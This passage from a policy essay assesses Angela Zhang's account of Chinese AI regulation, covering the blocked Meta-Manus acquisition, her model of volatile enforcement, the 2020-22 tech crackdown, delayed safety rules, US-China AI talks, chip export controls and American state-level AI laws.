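Zhang cites batteries as a precedent. China tied electric-car subsidies to the use of Chinese batteries, and she says that within about five years these batteries cost less than Japanese and Korean ones. There is some evidence that AI could follow. The delivery company Meituan recently trained a model entirely on domestic chips, and Zhang thinks the state's small stake in DeepSeek is meant to push in the same direction.

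The comparison with batteries is imperfect. Chinese carmakers could sell cars with inferior batteries to subsidised customers at home while the batteries improved. AI developers compete with foreign models that improve every few months, so a delay in getting good chips may harm them more. American export controls had also made advanced chips scarce before Beijing restricted purchases, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage Beijing caused.

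With automotive data, by contrast, the restriction falls most visibly on a foreign company. The outline of the Sinica Podcast episode with Zhang and Yang lists China's automotive data rules together with Tesla's stalled plans for its Full Self-Driving software, under the heading "guarding the moat". A carmaker that can't send Chinese road data to its engineers abroad has less material for adapting its software to Chinese roads. This helps Chinese competitors at home, but it leaves Chinese drivers with fewer products to choose from, and other countries could impose the same rule on Chinese cars.

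The restrictions on people may do the most harm in the long run. Zhang says the government reportedly withholds passports from top AI researchers. She also mentions a Financial Times report that the government discourages scientists in some fields from publishing in leading international journals, because the review process can reveal sensitive data. These limits keep knowledge from leaving, but researchers who can't travel learn less from colleagues abroad, and the most mobile ones have a reason to emigrate before they become important enough to lose their passports.

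### The Manus sale

Companies face similar limits. The best-known case is Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and launched the product in March 2025. That summer it moved to Singapore and laid off its staff in China. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* cites reports that it moved mainly to reduce its exposure to tightening Chinese regulation and to geopolitical risk. Singapore also offered easier access to chips.

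By the end of 2025 Manus reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, growing by 20 percent a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta agreed to buy it that December for about $2 billion and said Manus would close its operations in China.

The NDRC opened a security review the next month. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese authorities noted that the company still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and barred its co-founders from leaving China. In late April they blocked the deal. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that by August Meta was about to unwind the deal completely, and Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the acquisition. Zhang Jie's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, called this a "rare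 unwinding" of a high-profile technology deal.

Semafor's *Manus-Meta breakup could spell trouble for AI startups* (2026) argues that Beijing was thinking less about Manus than about the companies that might copy it. Zhang, without naming Manus, told The Innovator that the government's biggest worry is "Singapore washing", in which Chinese companies move abroad and sell directly to Western customers. On Sinica, the host Kaiser Kuo, not Zhang, brought up the Manus sale and the exit bans as examples of a "grabbing hand" that might be expected to strangle innovation.

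It is too early to measure the effect on growth. Investors put money into start-ups partly because they hope to sell them, and Beijing has now made a sale to the richest foreign buyers much less likely. Zhang says new start-ups no longer consider an American listing, and those that had thought of moving abroad are restructuring instead. So the policy is changing what companies do, but it is unknown whether fewer people will found them. Some founders may leave earlier, before they have built anything in China that the government could claim.

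The case also complicates Zhang's account of the ministries, because it shows that an agency can oppose strict rules on chatbots and still be very strict about who owns them. In 2023 the NDRC favored growth and resisted the CAC's strict draft. In 2026 it reviewed the Manus sale on security grounds, and the fast-growing company lost its buyer.

### Is control strict, or does development come first?

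In the introduction to her 2024 paper, Zhang writes that the government combines "strict information control" with industry-friendly regulation, but in the conclusion she says regulators have in practice "prioritized development rather than strict information control".

Regulation can be both strict and favorable to growth if the state tightly controls what a chatbot may say but makes it fairly easy for a compliant company to launch one. The record since 2023 supports this reading. More than 1,200 services have completed the national filing, all under the same political requirements, and the CAC has continued to remove content and act against products.

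In her conclusion, Zhang seems to go further and imply that officials give up some control when it gets in the way of growth. Approval figures can't support that, since an approved service has presumably satisfied the censors. Better evidence would be a commercially valuable product that officials allowed despite its political failings, but Zhang doesn't offer one. The case of ChatGPT suggests the opposite, since officials stopped Chinese companies from offering it, although they may also have wanted to protect domestic developers. Her introduction is more reliable on this point. The government has reduced the burden of control on companies, but there is little sign that it has relaxed the political limits.

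### The forecast that censorship would hold China back

Zhang cites two of the 2023 warnings that regulation, including content moderation, would hold back Chinese AI: a Washington Post article and a Foreign Affairs essay by Helen Toner and colleagues.

The strong version of this forecast, that censorship would cripple China's AI industry, has failed. Chinese models still trail the best American ones, but only by months. In the Innovator interview, Zhang put them "just a few months behind" and thought that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had narrowed the gap further.

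A likely reason is that political censorship affects a small share of what people use these models for. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen crackdown can still write software or solve equations, and those abilities matter a lot in comparisons between leading models. Developers could also train models on uncensored foreign text and correct the political answers afterwards, as Baidu's use of Reddit suggests.

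A more modest forecast, that censorship makes Chinese models somewhat worse or more expensive, may still be right. How far Chinese developers lag can't confirm it, because a shortage of advanced chips would also put them behind. They also don't all share the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led them to pursue other kinds of progress. To measure the effect of censorship, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model with and without its political training, and count the money and staff time spent on that training.

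## Volatile enforcement and delayed safety regulation

Zhang expects the government to treat AI companies leniently until something goes badly wrong, and then to change course abruptly. She bases this forecast on *High Wire*, which explains why Chinese regulators leave an industry alone for years and then crack down on it.

### The dynamic pyramid

Zhang (2022) developed an early version of the explanation in *Agility Over Stability*, an article on the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. It lists five features of Chinese regulation whose initials spell HAPPY: the process is hierarchical, top leaders are adaptable, regulators are parochial, companies are pliant, and the public has to "yelp" to be heard.

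In the book she arranges these players in a pyramid, with policymakers at the top, then regulators, companies and the public. She calls it dynamic because she borrows from systems theory, which studies how closely connected parts affect one another. As she explained to Hendrix, the model has three main features: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Volatility means that policy swings between lax and strict, and fragility means that even well-meant interventions do so much unexpected damage that the government has to retreat.

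Enforcement is volatile because officials' careers depend on their superiors. While the leadership favours an industry, an antitrust official who blocks a merger in it may seem to be defying national policy, but approving the merger carries little risk.

Once the leadership turns against the industry, the same official has to prove loyalty. In an April 2024 interview with The Wire China, Zhang added that agencies also compete for powers, so one that holds back may lose some to a more aggressive rival. Chinese companies rarely resist, and little stops an agency from going too far.

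Poor information makes the swings between lax regulation and crackdowns larger. News of a problem passes through many levels of officials, who lose or distort some of it. The leaders therefore learn of the harm each approach has done only when a small correction is no longer enough.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Zhang thinks commentators miss the regulators' real concerns when they attribute the crackdown to political infighting or see it as a deliberate assault on private business, two views noted in the HKU Bulletin (2022). The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* also cautions against explaining Chinese policy by the intrigues of senior leaders.

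In Zhang's account, the trouble began with the central bank's worries about Ant Group, an online finance company that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, controlled. Two private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow, had recently failed, and the bank feared having to rescue another. Ant was hurrying to sell shares to the public, and it presented itself as a technology company to get a higher price. At about $320 billion, its valuation was higher than that of JPMorgan. In October 2020 Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, and they took the matter to the top leadership. Events then moved quickly:

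- On 2 November 2020 financial regulators published draft rules on online microlending, which would have made Ant put more of its own money behind the loans it arranged.
- On 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to start.
- On 24 December the antitrust regulator announced, in one sentence on its website, that it was investigating Alibaba. The shares fell by more than 13%, a loss of over $100 billion.
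- In April 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the shares rose 7%.
- In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of Didi, a ride-hailing company, two days after it listed in New York.

The campaign also reached social media, food delivery and private tutoring, as ProMarket describes. By the time the government eased off in early 2022, Chinese tech companies had lost about $1.1 trillion in market value.

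Zhang sees few benefits in the crackdown. In Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she says it strengthened the dominant companies and scared off investors who might have funded new ones. She thinks regulators should have stopped the biggest acquisitions years earlier. The crackdown also left the state with more ways to intervene. Government-backed funds bought "golden shares" in subsidiaries of social media companies. These tiny stakes come with a board seat and a veto over some decisions.

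A Chinese regulator can hurt a company by doing very little, as the Alibaba case shows. A one-sentence notice cost Alibaba's shareholders far more than the fine did, because investors did not know how far the government would go.

Ant's history fits the model less well. The central bank had been tightening its oversight of online finance since 2018, while the leadership still favoured the industry. The bank would have had to deal with the consequences of a collapse, so it had its own reason to act early. The CAC has a similar reason to act early on political content, but no agency in Zhang's account has the same incentive to prevent AI accidents.

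### What the model predicts for AI

In the Wire China interview, Zhang said AI was "at the very beginning of the cycle". She predicted that regulators would protect large companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and MiniMax, though they might prosecute individuals who make deepfakes. Two months later, she told Hendrix that regulation would stay very lax "for quite some time until something really bad happened".

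She doesn't define how bad it would have to be. Her 2024 paper mentions accidents, disasters and widespread fraud, and the Ant case suggests that a threat to financial stability could also be enough.

The CAC could tighten enforcement without a new law, because the current leniency depends on provisional rules and on how officials choose to apply them. It could slow its approvals or demand tougher assessments almost at once, so investors who commit money to a developer for ten years can't count on the leniency lasting.

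Zhang's account of the crackdown suggests which AI companies are most exposed, though she doesn't rank them. Alibaba and Tencent were large consumer businesses, and each lost well over half its market value. Investors then moved toward the "hard tech" that the government wanted, such as chips. If the pattern repeats, companies with popular chatbots or companion apps are at greater risk than those helping to build a domestic chip industry. Publicly listed developers are also vulnerable to the kind of panic that hit Alibaba.

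Regulators may be more cautious about another crackdown because investors remember the last one. In December 2023, China's video game regulator published draft rules that it considered fairly routine, and investors sold off gaming shares. Zhang concludes that agencies now have to be extremely careful about anything the market might see as bad news. That could make them gentler, but it could also make them wait longer to act, which by her reasoning leads to a harsher correction.

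### Regulatory lag

A late crackdown would hurt investors, and Zhang also worries about harm to everyone else before it comes. In her 2024 paper, she argues that China's leniency could let dangers build up until they cause "AI-induced accidents and even disasters".

The Interim Measures cover only services for the public, so they leave out most industrial uses and all experiments in laboratories, where a dangerous capability would probably first appear. Even a public chatbot could pass its content-focused security assessment by avoiding forbidden political topics and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

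Ethics review could fill part of the gap, but the government leaves most reviews to the universities, research institutes, health organisations and companies whose work is being reviewed, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviews change anything. Zhang cites a 2023 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, which found that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. Those models were about as capable as GPT-3.5, so the finding is weak evidence of how developers test the far stronger models of 2026.

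Fierce competition in Chinese industry adds to Zhang's concern because it gives developers a reason to put safety second. So does China's large underground trade in counterfeit goods and fake online reviews, whose operators can use AI for fraud.

Mobilising the whole country behind AI makes these problems harder to correct. Local officials whose superiors want rapid growth have little reason to report unsafe projects, and political enthusiasm may override specialists' judgement.

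Some Western critics go further. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, whom Zhang cites, wrote in 2023 that China was "flirting with" an AI catastrophe because of its relaxed attitude to technological hazards and its record of mishandling crises. Zhang shares much of their concern, but she doesn't think the government is indifferent and expects it to act forcefully once a danger becomes obvious. She fears that by then the damage may be very expensive or impossible to undo. She points to Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage and the property slump as cases where the government responded late.

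Zhang's argument about delayed safety regulation is weaker where AI affects public opinion, because Chinese regulators have moved fast there. Her evidence of delay comes mostly from other areas.

### Has the cycle turned?

China has not cracked down on AI as it did on tech companies from 2020 to 2022. Approvals and state investment have grown, and so have the large developers, despite the CAC's content clean-up.

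The blocked sale of Manus comes closest to the old pattern because officials used their discretion suddenly and severely, as they did with Didi. But the case concerned the foreign ownership of one company, and agencies did not follow it with a broad campaign to punish the rest of the industry.

Regulators are meanwhile tightening their regulation of internet platforms again, to stop price wars and other self-defeating competition. Since October 2025 they have used hotels and restaurants as a testing ground. Caixin Global (2026) describes a list of 49 prohibited practices in eight categories. A company can read such a list and change its behaviour, which was impossible with the one-sentence notice about Alibaba. So far, regulation has been less volatile this time than Zhang's model would predict.

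The April 2026 rules on human-like AI are a better test of her ideas. Providers must make clear that users are talking to a machine and give extra protection to groups such as children and the elderly. The rules show that the government will restrict a consumer AI product for non-political reasons, even while it promotes the industry. They are also narrow, and no scandal on the scale of Ant's preceded them.

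They fit the account of Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who helped to write the scholars' draft AI law. Her essay *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) describes a "small, fast and targeted approach", in which regulators wait until a use of AI causes a concrete problem, write a rule for that use, and build on it when the next problem appears. She presents the approach favourably, and published the essay through China Watch, a think tank linked to the state-run China Daily. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends much the same method, which it calls "moving fast in small steps".

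Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has also described China's rules as targeted and iterative. The summary of *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) reads, "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off." This sequence counts against the view that regulation kills an AI industry, but it doesn't show that the rules helped, and it is compatible with Angela Zhang's view that they were mild.

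The incremental account better describes rule-making since 2022. China has issued limited rules every year or two, and they have grown stricter without any sudden reversal.

But it doesn't resolve the problem of regulatory lag. Zhang Linghan considers it a strength that regulators respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". Angela Zhang worries about this habit of waiting. Waiting does limited damage with companion chatbots, where emotional dependence develops gradually and regulators can correct their mistakes. It would work badly for a model that could disable a power grid, because the first observable harm might already be a disaster.

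The October 2026 guidance from the Party and the State Council does little to close that gap. The official text, which Xinhua published on 9 October, is a plan for developing "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth based on advanced technology. One of its 19 measures deals with AI specifically, and most of that measure promotes AI in traditional industries, phones, cars and humanoid robots. The call for risk monitoring and emergency response appears only in the measure's last sentence, with no deadline or responsible agency.

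The idea was also not new. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, wrote in the Guangming Daily the following week that China had consistently argued for such systems. A good emergency response system would address Zhang's concern, but a sentence in a growth plan is weak evidence that officials have built one.

According to Xinhua's summary, the same guidance includes a sharper warning that officials who rush into fashionable projects and cause major losses through blind investment will face serious consequences. The leadership seems at least as worried about an investment bubble as about dangerous AI, and the central bank's alarm about Ant was also over a bubble. A financial collapse among AI companies may therefore be more likely than a safety failure to trigger a crackdown.

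The security services are also paying attention to AI. In September 2026 David Cowhig, who translates Chinese policy texts, posted a state security text on AI and national security. He lists it in *Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy*. In Zhang's model, officials watch such publications for signs that the leadership is changing its mind. Such publications do not bind companies, however, and agencies have not followed this one with an enforcement campaign.

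Zhang's forecast of a crackdown remains untested, because she made it conditional on a disaster and gave no date. Regulators were lenient with consumer internet companies for about ten years before 2020, and the generative AI rules are only three years old. A serious AI accident in China would test the forecast. Zhang's account would gain support if agencies all acted against the big developers within weeks, while a single carefully drafted rule would support the incremental account.

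### Cooperation with the United States

Zhang's first remedy is international rules, which she argues can partly replace a country's own safety rules where those are weak. She says the United States and China should work together to stop advanced AI systems from spreading, and she criticises Western politicians who want to exclude China from safety talks on ideological grounds.

The two governments have moved in this direction. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that two years later they agreed to resume talks, and that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Officials met again in mid-September 2026. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents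 and to hold another round of talks in November, according to 央视新闻's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report.

Critics doubt China's motives, and Wong (2026) argues in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that countries setting AI standards can strengthen their own technological position. This is a good reason to bargain carefully over standards, but a weaker reason to refuse to exchange warnings about accidents, because both sides need those warnings.

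If, as Zhang's model implies, bad news travels slowly from Chinese laboratories to Chinese leaders, those leaders may have little to report through an incident channel. They could sincerely promise to control a dangerous model without knowing that a Chinese company had built it. An international agreement would therefore help only if China also improved its domestic oversight.

### Chip export controls

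Zhang also wants the United States to rethink its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. She argues that they push China toward self-reliance, make its AI development harder for Americans to track, and make the two countries less willing to cooperate. After Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, Huawei gained customers for its alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and industry analysts called the ban "a huge gift" to the company.

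In her 2024 interview with Hendrix, Zhang conceded the best argument against her position, that the controls make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up. If China's safety oversight is as weak as she believes, a delay has some value because it gives regulators more time before Chinese companies build the most dangerous systems.

The events of 2026 weaken her case further. Beijing itself now restricts purchases of Nvidia's chips, so looser American rules would probably not make China give up on self-reliance. The AI dialogue also resumed while Chinese experts such as Xue Lan were still complaining about export controls, so the controls did not prevent the talks, though they may limit what the talks achieve. Her point about visibility is also uncertain, since a company that sells chips to a laboratory doesn't necessarily learn what the laboratory trains on them.

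### American decentralisation

In November 2025 Zhang used the model to defend the American system. *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (Zhang, 2025) responds to the common claim that the United States is deregulating AI. The Trump administration had withdrawn federal rules, but by October lawmakers in 42 states had introduced 210 bills to regulate private companies' use of AI. California had passed safeguards for companion chatbots, Colorado had a law against algorithmic discrimination, and Texas had restricted manipulative uses. Courts could also act when someone sued.

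In the essay, which the Dhaka Courier reprinted in full, she argues that this untidy system is sturdier than China's because states can try different rules and copy the ones that work, and competition for investment discourages them from going too far. One state's mistake also does less damage than a mistake in Beijing, which affects the whole country.

The usual objection is that companies can't comply with 50 sets of rules. Zhang replies that they rarely have to, because they tend to adopt the strictest workable standard everywhere, as carmakers did with California's emissions rules. This answers the objection about compliance costs but undermines her point about experiments. If every company follows California, the country learns little from the other 49 states, and a mistake in California spreads nationally.

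National security is a more serious difficulty. Jianli Yang, writing about the failed attempt to block state AI laws, argues that state policies are inherently limited in the rivalry with China, where the federal government must lead. A state legislature can regulate chatbots for children, but it can't negotiate an incident channel with Beijing or control chip exports.

Zhang made a related criticism in 2024, when she told Hendrix that American technology policy toward China suffers from a "democratic deficit" because the president and federal agencies can act quickly with little judicial review. She applied the dynamic pyramid to that policy, citing the shifting decisions on TikTok. Federal involvement in AI has grown since her 2025 essay. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model posed too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly, members of the Trump administration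 became more open to some regulation, and the president issued an executive order. The more Washington treats AI as a security matter, the more American policy will depend on the kind of central discretion that Zhang considers fragile in China.
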